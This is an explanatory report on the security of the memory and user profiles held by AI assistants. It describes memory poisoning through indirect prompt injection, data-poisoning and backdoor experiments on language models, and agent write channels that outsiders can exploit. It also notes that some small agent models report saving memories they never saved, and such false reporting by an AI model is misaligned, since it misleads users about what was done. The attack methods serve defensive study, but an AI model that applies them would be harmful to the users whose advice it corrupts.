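# Security of the user models and memory held by AI systems

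## What AI systems store about their users and how they use it

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot store information about their users and draw on it in later conversations. Users enter some of this information deliberately, and the software infers the rest from earlier chats. The record saves users from explaining their circumstances again in each conversation. It is also a target for attackers, because someone who changes a user's record can change the advice that user receives for months, and someone who reads it may learn about the user's health, money or plans.

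The *user model* is everything an AI system holds or infers about a user and uses to shape its behaviour towards them. *Stored memory* is the part of the user model that the system keeps between conversations as notes, summaries, files or database entries. The distinction matters for security because a false entry in stored memory continues to affect the system's behaviour after the conversation that produced it has ended.

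### Three forms of user model

The simplest thing an AI system stores about a user is an explicit entry. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes two kinds. Users write custom instructions to tell ChatGPT what to consider and how to respond. Saved memories are details that the user asks ChatGPT to remember or that ChatGPT saves by itself as useful context. Gemini has a similar feature, which Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) calls "Instructions for Gemini". Users can usually recognise an explicit entry, since it is a short statement and often their own.

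A derived profile is a summary of past conversations that the system writes itself. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, ChatGPT now writes one in continuous prose under headings such as work, hobbies and travel, and updates it in the background without being asked. Google's notice lists "chat summaries and personalised insights" among the data Gemini generates. Such a profile can contain statements the user never made, and a false statement is harder to spot because users expect unfamiliar wording in a paraphrase.

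The remaining form exists only in a language model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes from the words of a conversation. These numbers carry information about who seems to be writing. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for this information in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. They generated 13,900 conversations in which a language model played users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They then trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read one attribute from the activations. The best probes identified the correct category in 94 to 98% of held-out conversations.

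Being able to read an attribute from a model's activations does not show that the model uses it, so Chen and colleagues also pushed the activations towards a different kind of user and compared the answers to 30 questions per attribute. When they used the probes they had built for steering, the answers changed in the expected direction for 93 to 100% of the questions. In one case, the change affected the facts the user was given, not just tone or emphasis. Asked about transport to Hawaii, the chatbot at first offered both direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set its internal representation of the user to low socioeconomic status, it said that no direct flights were available.

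Role-played users are a poor substitute for real ones, a concern that later work partly supports. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested related probes, trained on prompts that state or strongly hint at a user attribute. The probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts, but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. Holmov and colleagues therefore took real chats, had three models answer multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the person writing, and compressed the activations behind those answers into a vector of 128 numbers. Editing that vector in Llama-3.1-8B changed the model's answer about the user in 78% of trials, compared with 21% for the same kind of edit on the raw activations. Editing the vector also changed, on average, 37% of the answers about other attributes.

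Ordinary cues can trigger these inferences. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) wrote pairs of dialogues that differed only in small hints, such as a festival or a piece of slang, and asked five models for film recommendations. Depending on the model, the recommendations shifted significantly in four to seven of nine demographic conditions. All five models changed their recommendations significantly when the hints suggested that the user was Black or a child, but none did when the hints suggested that the user was white. The correlation between the size of the internal change and the size of the shift in recommendations reached 0.87, but it was weak or absent in many conditions. Telling a model to ignore demographics sometimes increased the stereotyping.

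Outsiders cannot edit a commercial assistant's activations without access to the model's internals, but they may be able to change the text it reads. If a hint in a dialogue can shift what the model infers, a saved entry that the model reads should be able to as well. For example, a false note about a tight budget might affect which flights the assistant mentions to the user. This inference comes from experiments on conversations and needs to be tested on stored entries.

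### A traveller's profile

Suppose that an assistant holds five entries about a woman who travels often:

1. She lives in Lisbon.
2. She is a vegetarian.
3. She wants an aisle seat.
4. She flies to Zurich every month for treatment at a clinic.
5. She prefers to book through Corvane Travel.

The first four entries are true, but the fifth is false. She has never dealt with Corvane Travel (an invented firm), and someone else caused the assistant to store the sentence. Its wording is as short and plausible as that of the entry about the aisle seat, so a helpful assistant has every reason to act on both. *Provenance*, a record of where an entry came from and who had authority to create it, would distinguish them.

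### From writing to use

Take the true entry about her diet first. In January she asks for a restaurant and mentions that she eats no meat. The system writes a note and stores it. In July she opens a new conversation and asks for a three-day plan for Singapore; the system retrieves the note, and the model uses it to choose where she should eat. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, put this cycle into two formulas. The first covers January:

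M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

M is the set of entries the system already holds. U is everything it receives in the session, which means the user's request together with any document, web page or email attached to it. W is the writing mechanism; it looks at the input and at the existing entries and returns whatever it judges worth keeping. The sign ∪ adds the result to the old set, and M′ is the memory afterwards. The second formula covers July:

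y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

U′ is the new request, R retrieves the entries that seem relevant to it, and G is the language model, which produces the answer y from the request and those entries.

W works on the whole of U, including the attached document, which a stranger may have written. The document is gone by the time G produces its answer. If the document caused the system to store the sentence about Corvane Travel, only that sentence remains in July, and the system treats it as something the traveller said herself.

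The union sign simplifies what some products do, since a union can only add entries. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of a new memory system, describes a process that also revises existing entries, so a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore later becomes a note about a past trip. M′ = W(U, M) describes such a system more accurately, because each pass returns a new record, in which a false entry may survive, merge with a true one or disappear.

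Because the stages come one after the other, researchers can measure each separately. The *write rate* is the share of attempts in which the attacker's content ends up in stored memory. The *retrieval rate* is the share of later sessions, or of planted entries, in which that content returns to the model's context (the text available to it when it answers). These two bases give different figures, so readers need to know which was used. The *use rate* is how often the system acts as the attacker wanted when the content is in context. An attack works only if all three stages succeed, and the *end-to-end rate* is the share of attempts in which they do. If each rate covers only the cases that passed the previous stage, the end-to-end rate is their product. With invented figures of 90% for writing, 50% for retrieval and 60% for use, it is 27%. An attack with a high write rate can therefore pose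 only a modest risk, though even a low write rate can matter when the attacker reaches many people.

Storage rules determine how long an entry lasts. OpenAI keeps saved memories separately from chat history, and deleting a chat does not delete the memories that came from it. Claude's entries also outlast the conversations they came from. Deleting only a memory may leave its source in place, and OpenAI tells users who want to remove a saved memory fully to delete the memory, the chat where they first shared the information, and any other source that holds it.

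### Who writes the entries, and what selects them

In one design, the answering model writes its own memory during the conversation by issuing a *tool call*, a structured request that the surrounding software carries out. In the other, a separate memory manager, such as the Mem0 software, extracts facts from the exchange. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that such a manager runs on its own schedule, so a defence operating inside the conversation comes too late to stop the manager from storing an entry. Under the tool design, a model that recognises a hostile instruction can decline to store it. With a separate manager, the answering model may ignore the instruction, but the manager may still record it as a fact about the user unless the manager has its own defences.

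The simplest retrieval method is to put every entry in the context of every conversation. The older version of Claude's memory came close to this. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, it condensed the user's chats into one summary, updated it every 24 hours and added it to each new conversation outside a project. An attacker has little to do at the retrieval stage, because anything that remains in the summary is included each time. The method is limited by space, since a long record leaves less room for other text.

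Similarity search loads only what resembles the question. An *embedding* function e turns each entry m and each question q into a list of numbers, and the system compares the two by the angle between them:

sim(m, q) = e(m) · e(q) / (‖e(m)‖ ‖e(q)‖)

The result is close to 1 when the texts are similar in meaning. If the traveller asks for a flight to Oslo, the entries about the aisle seat and Corvane Travel should score high and the one about her diet low. A planted entry can therefore go unused for weeks and then be retrieved when she is about to spend money. An entry's wording affects its score a good deal, so an attacker who can guess the likely questions can phrase the entry to match them.

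A system can also use a language model to read the request and select the parts of the record that would help. The model can make connections that similarity search would miss, such as retrieving an entry that says the user is vegetarian when the user asks about a long flight. Because the model also reads the stored text, an entry might contain wording that manipulates it into selecting that entry.

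### Designs in current products

Developers describe their products at different levels of detail, and the designs have changed quickly. Pulipaka and colleagues class ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as assistants that write memory through a tool, but for ChatGPT that description predates the change of June 2026. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, wrote entries during the conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember something. OpenAI added a background process in April 2025 and made it the foundation of the 2026 version. Claude has moved in the opposite direction, from summarising conversations afterwards to saving separate topics during the chat. Attack results for either product therefore describe a particular version of its memory.

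| Product | How entries arise | How they reach a later answer | What the user can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (improved memory) | A background process builds a summary from many chats; files and connected apps can contribute | ChatGPT looks for context when it is likely to improve the answer | A summary that omits some details; sources under some answers |
| Claude (current version) | Claude saves topics during the chat, by itself or on request | A search tool finds past chats; Anthropic does not specify how topics are selected | The full list of topics, with editing and deletion |
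| Gemini | Users write instructions; Gemini generates chat summaries and insights | Gemini analyses the prompt and determines whether personal context would help | A memory summary, for eligible users |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Copilot keeps preferences, context and explicit instructions as saved facts | Microsoft gives no mechanism in its February 2026 post | A list of saved memories, with deletion |

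The entry for Copilot is based on *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button?*, a post by Microsoft's security researchers about attempts to plant promotional memories. Google briefly describes Gemini's selection step on its product page but does not name the technique. Claude searches past chats using *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the system finds relevant passages and gives them to the model, and users see each search as a tool call. OpenAI says only that ChatGPT does not search the chat history for every response. But it advises people to use saved memories for anything they want ChatGPT to always keep in mind, which suggests that these older, explicit entries are more reliably included in the context than the chat history is.

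Users can also import memory from another assistant. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* explains that the user copies a prompt into the old assistant, which writes a profile, and then pastes that profile into Gemini. Claude also has an experimental import feature. If the traveller moved to a new assistant this way, the sentence about Corvane Travel could be copied along with the other four, and the new assistant would receive it in text that she had supplied herself.

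AI systems differ in how much of their memory users can inspect, even though their settings pages look similar. Anthropic states that everything Claude remembers appears in the list of topics. ChatGPT's summary is a high-level view, and OpenAI warns that the sources shown under an answer may not include every factor that shaped it. A user who checks the summary for a false entry might not find it and might still receive answers that depend on it. Background synthesis does benefit honest users. In OpenAI's own tests, The Decoder reports, success at recalling facts rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system to 82.8% with the new one, and success at taking preferences into account rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. But a system that applies genuine preferences more reliably will presumably also apply false ones more reliably if it cannot tell them apart.

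### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Security engineers usually sort harms to information into three categories, and all three can affect the traveller's profile. *Integrity* means that the record is correct and that only authorized people change it. The fifth entry violates integrity. *Memory poisoning* is causing a system to store false or hostile content that it will later treat as trusted. The damage need not look like an attack. For example, she asks for a flight, the assistant suggests Corvane Travel, and she pays a little more than she had to.

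*Confidentiality* means that only people entitled to the information can obtain it. The sensitive entry here is the one about the clinic. Claude would not save it by default, because Anthropic excludes health, religion, politics and similar topics unless the user opts in. *Memory extraction* is getting a system to reveal stored information about a user to someone not entitled to it. In the simplest case, the system mentions the clinic in an answer to the wrong person. Salha-Galvan and Xu (2026) show in *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* that leaks can be far less direct. The assistant might pass the clinic entry to a hotel-booking tool that doesn't need it, or infer an illness from the monthly flights alone. It might keep recommending hotels near the hospital, and a colleague who saw the screen could infer the illness. Several answers might also reveal the illness together,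 even if each is harmless alone. They argue that auditors should therefore examine the whole system over time, because it can leak even when every component passes its own test.

*Availability* means that the information is there when its owner needs it. An attacker who got the entry saying a user is vegetarian deleted would cause an unsuitable meal, but losing an allergy note could be dangerous. Suppressing an entry can have the same effect as deleting it. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" control reduces references to a piece of information but leaves its source in place. A similar instruction from someone other than the user would make a true entry useless without removing it.

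*Indirect prompt injection* is one way to cause such harms. An attacker places instructions in content that an AI system reads, such as a web page or email, so that the system follows them. The attacker does not need access to the traveller's account, only to something her assistant will read. The attack also does not change the model's *weights*, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it turns input into output. The weights are normally the same for every user. *Data poisoning* corrupts the data used to train a model and so affects its weights, which means it can reach anyone who uses the model, whereas the sentence about Corvane Travel affects one traveller.

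## How these attacks differ from attacks on training data and weights

Suppose that Corvane Travel, the invented firm in the traveller's profile, wants an AI assistant to recommend it. It could publish promotional text in the hope that a developer trains a model on it. It could also alter the weights of a finished model, or cause the assistant to store the false sentence about the traveller's preferred booking firm. In all three cases, the assistant suggests Corvane Travel when the traveller asks for a flight.

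| | Poisoned training documents | Altered weights | False entry in the traveller's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Ability to publish text that a developer will collect, or a role in supplying training data | Ability to change the model file, or to distribute a modified copy | Ability to put text where her assistant will read it, such as a web page or email |
| When it takes effect | After the next training run that includes the text | When someone loads the changed file | When the system retrieves the stored entry |
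| Whom it affects | Everyone who uses the model, or everyone whose request contains a trigger | The same | One traveller |
| How to detect it | Search the training data and test the model | Compare the file with a trusted copy | Read the entries, trace their origin and ask her |
| How to undo it | Remove the documents and retrain; further clean training sometimes helps | Restore the trusted copy | Delete the entry, its source and anything derived from it |

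The table describes typical cases, and several of its contrasts have exceptions.

### Poisoned training documents

*Pretraining*, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, uses text from across the web. A firm can therefore try to influence a model by posting comments under other people's articles. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such comments would reach the training data. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers draw on, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then simulated the attack by replacing existing comments in the archived pages with their own text. Of these replacements, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the survivors passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying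 the three figures gives the chance that an attempt on a given page succeeds:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 planted documents in the final collection has to try about 190,000 pages. Automated posting makes that feasible, but the estimate is based on one set of filters and may not account for websites' defences against bots.

Graf and colleagues also tested whether such text changes a model. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion *parameters* (the numbers that make up the weights) on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. This is close to what Corvane Travel wants. When 0.1% of the training text was promotional, the largest model favoured the promoted company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. The researchers then trained the models to follow instructions using only clean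 data, and the largest model's difference from a clean model fell from 19 percentage points to 2.6. Smaller models kept more of the planted preference.

A *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, may survive further training better. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained three models from scratch and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. Planted documents made up 0.1% of the pretraining text. They stated, as if it were ordinary technical knowledge, that a malicious command belonged with file paths containing a certain company's name. After three stages of further training on clean data, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the prompts that contained such a path, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model.

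Larger models kept less of the planted preference in one experiment but more of the backdoor in the other, perhaps because the two behaviours differ. Instruction training shapes how a model answers ordinary questions, including questions about companies, but it may never affect a rule about an unusual file path. Hu and colleagues similarly suggest that clean training can teach an agent how to act without correcting the false association it has already learned.

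Corvane Travel could use a trigger as ordinary as the word "flight". *AutoBackdoor* (2025) used the phrase "fast food" to make models recommend McDonald's, with between 10 and 200 poisoned examples added during *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) used training examples about organic chemistry to make a model insert a recommendation for NordVPN, a privacy service, into its answers. An outsider can rarely add text directly to a fine-tuning dataset, but a supplier of training data can. Corvane Travel could secretly pay such a supplier, as a third party does in the attack that *SteganoBackdoor* (2025) describes.

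Searching the training data for the firm's name would catch a crude attempt but miss the method in *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025), which was developed to help dataset owners trace the use of their data. The researchers planted text that taught models secret responses to secret prompts, though neither the prompts nor the responses appeared anywhere in the training text. The planted text made up less than 0.005% of the total.

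### The 250-document experiment

Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

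The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each had about 20 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of training text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and trained every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

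The researchers measured success by *perplexity*, which is higher when text is less predictable. They gave each model 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 with the trigger as noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at the end of training for every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, yet attacking it took no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of that model's training text.

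Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution by clean data.

However, producing gibberish is a simpler behaviour than recommending a firm in suitable conversations. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a separate test, continued training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. Their largest model was also small compared with leading commercial ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026)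 rightly concludes that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not show that 250 documents could install a complex policy for stealing data in a leading model.

Later work supports this caution. Hu and colleagues planted 2,500 documents in one run, ten times as many as in the gibberish experiment, and used a rare string as the trigger. The finished agent produced the malicious command for only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also shows experimentally that a model's sensitivity to poison varies with its size and with how far training has progressed. That a constant number of poisoned documents is enough has therefore been shown only for particular behaviours under particular conditions.

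Anthropic argues in its account of the experiment that an attacker's main obstacle is getting chosen text into the training data, rather than the number of documents needed. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make it longer. Defenders also have an advantage because they can inspect both the data and the trained model after the attacker has committed to the poisoned text. Corvane Travel faces neither problem if its target is a single traveller. It needs her assistant to read one document and store one sentence, and she may be the only person who ever has reason to look at the result.

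### Altered weights

An attacker who can change the weights directly does not have to get text past a developer's filters. Corvane Travel could fine-tune a copy of the model to favour the firm, then swap it for the original. This requires an insider or an intruder with write access to the developer's servers. With an *open-weight* model, whose weights anyone can download, an attacker can instead publish a modified copy under a convincing name. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) classes this as a supply-chain attack, separate from data poisoning, because the harm comes from distributing a compromised model to people who build on it.

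The best-known work on protecting weights deals with theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, set out how developers could stop attackers from stealing them. According to a summary of the same name by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, it identifies 38 distinct ways to attack. The report estimates which attackers could use each one, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, and defines five security levels. SecurityWeek, which interviewed two of the report's authors, notes that it applies only to private models.

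A thief who copies the weights breaches confidentiality but leaves the original unchanged, so the traveller's assistant would still give the same answers. An attacker who substitutes a model that favours Corvane Travel breaches integrity. *AI Integrity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that integrity receives too little attention. Organisations such as RAND have worked on confidentiality, and companies have a commercial reason to keep their systems available.

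Later work has developed RAND's highest level, Security Level 5, which is meant to protect against top-priority operations by the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn that level into a standard for data centres. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) extends the goal from preventing theft to also preventing manipulation. Its design for data centres that run trained models uses strictly separated systems and one-way data links to protect the confidentiality and integrity of the weights, the algorithms and the *inference data*, the information a model processes when it answers users.

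If stored memory counts as inference data, such a data centre could stop an intruder from editing the traveller's profile. But it would not stop her assistant from reading an email and storing the false sentence in the usual way, and it would then protect that sentence along with the four true ones.

### Why a checksum can verify weights but not a preference

A *checksum* is a short string that software computes from a file. With a suitable method, changing even one number in the weights produces a different string. The developer records the checksum h(w) of the approved weights w. Before loading a file w′, the operator computes its checksum and checks whether

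h(w′) = h(w)

The test can be run without understanding what the weights do. It works because there is one approved file, which stays the same until the developer releases another. It does not show that the approved file was good. A model trained on poisoned documents passes because its weights are the ones the developer approved.

A benchmark tests what the model does, using a shared set of questions and answers. Because many people use the same model and can agree on the expected answers, one organisation can run the test for all of them. The test can reveal general damage and any specific behaviour the testers thought to look for, but it can miss backdoors. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean model. A benchmark therefore gives weaker assurance about weights than a checksum does.

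Neither method works in the same way for the traveller's preferences. In the notation of the previous section, each session can turn her memory M into a new memory M′. h(M′) differs from h(M) both when she decides that she now prefers a window seat and when the system adds the sentence about Corvane Travel. The system could detect edits made to the database between sessions by recording a new checksum after each update. But if the writing mechanism has already accepted a false entry, the new checksum can only show whether that entry has changed since.

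A shared benchmark fails because questions like "Which booking firm does this user prefer?" have different correct answers for different people. Corvane Travel could be the right answer for another customer. The test would need a separate answer key for each person. Only the traveller can supply hers, and she would have to update it whenever she changed her mind.

Some entries are easier to judge than others. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planted note that the user prefers to skip two-factor authentication, the extra check at login. A developer can forbid such an entry for all users but cannot sensibly forbid a preference for a particular travel agency. The developer can still record where that preference came from, which shows whose claim it is but does not prove that it is true.

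### Exceptions to the differences

The difference in reach is less clear-cut than the table suggests. Hu and colleagues chose file paths containing a company's name because such paths occur naturally on that company's machines, so only that company would be harmed even if everyone used the poisoned model. Weights can also belong to a single customer. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service, which gave them a separate version for their own use.

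False memories can also reach many people. If a team shares one memory store, an entry from one member's document can affect everyone. Dash and colleagues left shared stores out of their study because these give the attacker a stronger position. An attacker can also send out links that open an assistant with a prewritten request to remember a company. The attacker doesn't need a new attack for each victim. Pulipaka and colleagues searched for reusable wording that could carry many different false memories and work in documents it had not been written for. Hypothetically, if 100,000 assistants read a page and the end-to-end success rate were 1%, the attacker would influence 1,000 people.

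A mass attack on memory may be harder to repair than a poisoned model because it creates thousands of separate false entries, perhaps in different words, and someone has to find each one. A developer that discovers altered weights can protect all its users at once by restoring a single file, provided that it still has a trusted copy.

Deleting a false entry is simple only if nothing else depends on it. A summary may already include the claim, and planted content can spread to other entries. Some agents also turn completed tasks into reusable procedures. Dash and colleagues describe how such an agent can treat every run without an error as evidence that the procedure works, and build later versions around a planted step. Deleting the original entry would leave that step in place. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, gives an example from a real product in *Memory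 Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*. In an attack called MemoryTrap, researchers at Cisco used a malicious software package to change both the stored memory and the global configuration of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so cleaning the memory alone would not have been enough.

Developers do not always have to retrain a model from scratch after its training data is poisoned, although Graf and colleagues warn that they may have to. Ordinary instruction training can weaken a planted preference, but not a backdoor like the one in the file-path experiment.

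The attacks also differ in who can notice them. Stored memory is usually written in plain language, so the traveller can recognise the sentence about Corvane Travel as false if the product shows it to her. Nobody can detect a preference for a travel firm by reading a model's billions of weights. But if a model recommends Corvane Travel to everyone, any journalist or competitor can open an account and observe it. A false memory doesn't affect the answers a new account gets, so an investigator would need access to the traveller's account.

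The same access can be enough for both data poisoning and memory poisoning. A comment on a travel website might influence an assistant that reads the page today and, if it passes the developer's data filters, a model trained on it next year.

### Whether memory poisoning is a separate class of attack

Security researchers disagree about whether memory poisoning is a delayed form of prompt injection or a different kind of attack. Their view affects which defences they expect to work.

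The argument for regarding attacks on memory as stored prompt injection is that both have the same cause. Language models receive instructions and data as one sequence of text, with no reliable boundary between them, so an instruction in a web page may cause an assistant to save a memory, just as it may cause it to send an email. On this view, saving a memory is one more action that untrusted text should not be able to trigger. The attack that Pulipaka and colleagues studied fits this description. Its hidden text contains both the false memory and instructions designed to make the system store that memory as though it were genuine.

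Web security has a similar problem in *cross-site scripting*, where an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in a visitor's browser. Sometimes the code arrives in a link and runs immediately, and sometimes the website stores it and runs it for later visitors. Security engineers treat both as the same weakness, because in each case the website has failed to keep untrusted text separate from code. Storage makes the attack last longer and reach more people, but the main remedy is the same. By analogy, an AI system that reliably refused to follow instructions from web pages and emails would prevent both immediate and delayed prompt injection.

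Dash and colleagues take the opposite view and call memory poisoning "fundamentally different from prompt injection". They argue partly that prompt injection needs the hostile text in the model's context every time, whereas memory poisoning needs only one successful write. But a stored entry also has to return to the context before it can have any effect, so this argument is not decisive.

Their better argument concerns false claims that contain no instruction. Suppose the traveller receives a booking confirmation that falsely describes Corvane Travel as her usual agency. The message does not ask the assistant to remember anything, but the assistant stores the claim because its developer told it to save useful facts about the user. A perfect barrier between instructions and data would not help, because the assistant would correctly treat the claim as data and then save it. A filter that looks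 for commands would miss it too, and the detectors that Dash and colleagues tested caught such claims less often than explicit commands.

Measurements of how often hostile content enters memory give each side some support. Dash and colleagues tested two AI agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. In OpenClaw, plausible false facts entered memory in 8.3% of tests and explicit commands in 18.3%. In HERMES, which saves information more readily, false facts entered in 64.5% of tests and explicit commands in 42.7%. An attacker can therefore succeed without giving any instruction when the system saves information readily. Both agents ran the same language model, and many tests supplied the hostile content as a labelled block of text instead of having the agent fetch it, so the exact rates may not carry over to other products.

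However, the claim of a fundamental difference does not hold for all memory poisoning. Two of the six attack types in that study are commands to save something, which are prompt injection by any ordinary definition. The distinction is also unclear in OWASP's article, where the co-lead of OWASP's separate risk category for memory and context poisoning calls MemoryTrap "persistent prompt injection" but also insists that it was more than another prompt injection story.

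A more useful test is whether the attack would still work if the assistant never obeyed instructions from untrusted sources. A command to save Corvane Travel as a preference would fail, so it belongs with prompt injection. The misleading booking confirmation would still work, and it more closely resembles data poisoning because the system learns a false statement from material that looks normal. Hu and colleagues found that plain statements could be effective in training too. Documents that described the false rule as a fact produced the 92.7% success rate, compared with 3.2% for documents that demonstrated it in sample conversations.

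Recording where each claim came from could help against both forms of memory poisoning, since the assistant could then ask the traveller before treating a claim from an email as her preference. But confirmations from her real travel agency look much like an attacker's emails, and she may want the assistant to learn from those confirmations without asking her each time.

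## How false entries get into a user's memory

A genuine confirmation from the traveller's agency and a false one from Corvane Travel enter her memory in the same way. Dash and colleagues looked for where this process can fail. They identified four *write channels*, the ways an AI agent comes to store something, and nine weaknesses that let an outsider use them. From these they derived six classes of attack.

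The attacker in Dash and colleagues' study can only place text in something the agent will read. The attacker cannot read or edit the memory, change the developer's instructions, send messages as the user or see the model's reasoning, and does not know which model the agent runs. The planted text has to cause a write to memory, determine the entry's content, and produce an entry that the system retrieves in a later session. Dash and colleagues count a write as successful if memory afterwards contains the intended statement or a paraphrase of it, so the attacker does not need to control the exact wording.

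### Four write channels

The simplest channel is an explicit instruction. A traveller tells her assistant to remember that she wants an aisle seat, and it saves the sentence. The instruction determines what is saved and when, and the assistant does not judge whether the information is worth keeping. OpenClaw's documentation recommends saving facts this way. An attacker can use this channel if the assistant treats a sentence in an email as though the traveller had typed it.

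An instruction changes memory only when the model issues the tool call that writes to it. Nous Research, the developer of HERMES, warns in its manual page *Persistent Memory* that small models often report saving a fact when they have not. Anyone testing an attack therefore has to inspect the memory itself, as Dash and colleagues did, rather than rely on the agent's reply.

A standing policy lets the agent save things that nobody has asked it to save. The policy is part of the *system prompt*, the developer's instructions that the model reads before each conversation, and is typically an instruction to keep useful information. Any text that arrives during a task can trigger a write, because the model uses the policy to judge what to save. HERMES saves preferences, corrections and facts about the user's computer unprompted, and can save more during a background review after an exchange. According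 to Nous Research, the user by default sees only a short notice that memory has changed, without the new text. Users can require approval for every write, but they have to turn that setting on.

Agents also write to memory when the context fills up or a session ends. They summarise the conversation, a step called *compaction*, and save the summary. A software limit triggers the write, but what the summary keeps depends on the summarising prompt and the model. Before compaction, OpenClaw runs a silent extra turn that reminds the agent to save anything important.

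HERMES has two memory files, which hold at most 2,200 and 1,375 characters. Dash and colleagues describe the 2,200-character limit as a compaction threshold, but according to Nous Research's current manual, HERMES condenses nothing automatically, so a write that would exceed the limit fails, and the agent has to shorten or remove other entries before trying again. The agent could therefore remove a true entry to make room for a false one.

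The fourth channel turns a completed task into a reusable procedure, which HERMES calls a *skill*. After the agent finds a new way of working, recovers from an error, receives a correction or simply succeeds, it decides whether the steps are worth reusing and, if so, writes them down. Suppose it books a trip to Zurich using an online guide that includes a step to request a fare from Corvane Travel. The skill could repeat that step for every later trip. A false procedure can do more harm than a false fact because the agent follows it step by step. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, the approval setting also covers skills, again only if the user has switched it on.

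Dash and colleagues give each channel a trigger and a decision function:

φ : C → {0, 1}

The agent decides whether to write to memory based on the text in the model's context. An explicit instruction triggers a write as soon as the agent detects it. In the other three channels, the model first reasons about the context, so an attacker does not need to give a command but has to guess what the model will consider worth keeping. Public documentation makes guessing easier, since it may describe how an agent creates skills or how much text its context can hold.

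### Why outsiders can use these channels

Two of the nine weaknesses lie in the language model, two in the prompts that govern it and five in the surrounding software.

Prompt injection works because the model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. A label may mark where Corvane Travel's email begins, but nothing forces the model to treat the email as information only.

The model also cannot reliably trace a statement to its source when messages, emails and search results share a context, and a summary may drop the source altogether. In *Stored Is Not Supported*, He and Yu (2026) describe a possible case in which an untrusted document claims that the user prefers to disclose data publicly, and a background process summarizes the claim in the user's profile. In a later session, the agent retrieves the summary and tells the user that she asked it to share the information.

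Losing track of sources can also make one claim look like several. If the assistant makes three notes from a single Corvane Travel email, it may later treat them as three pieces of evidence. He and Yu propose tracing every entry back to its original sources. They call two entries u and v independent only if each has at least one recognised source and the two sets of sources, R(u) and R(v), have no member in common:

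R(u) ∩ R(v) = ∅

The three notes fail this test because they all trace back to the same email. The work by He and Yu is a formal specification, which they checked against 24 cases written by hand. It explains how such mistakes can arise, but does not measure how often real assistants make them.

A claim can change when an agent saves it to memory, even without an attacker. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user made a claim in one session and the agent sometimes recorded it more confidently than the user had stated it. When the researchers edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less in a new session. The traveller might remark that Corvane Travel looks cheap and later find that her assistant has recorded a preference for it.

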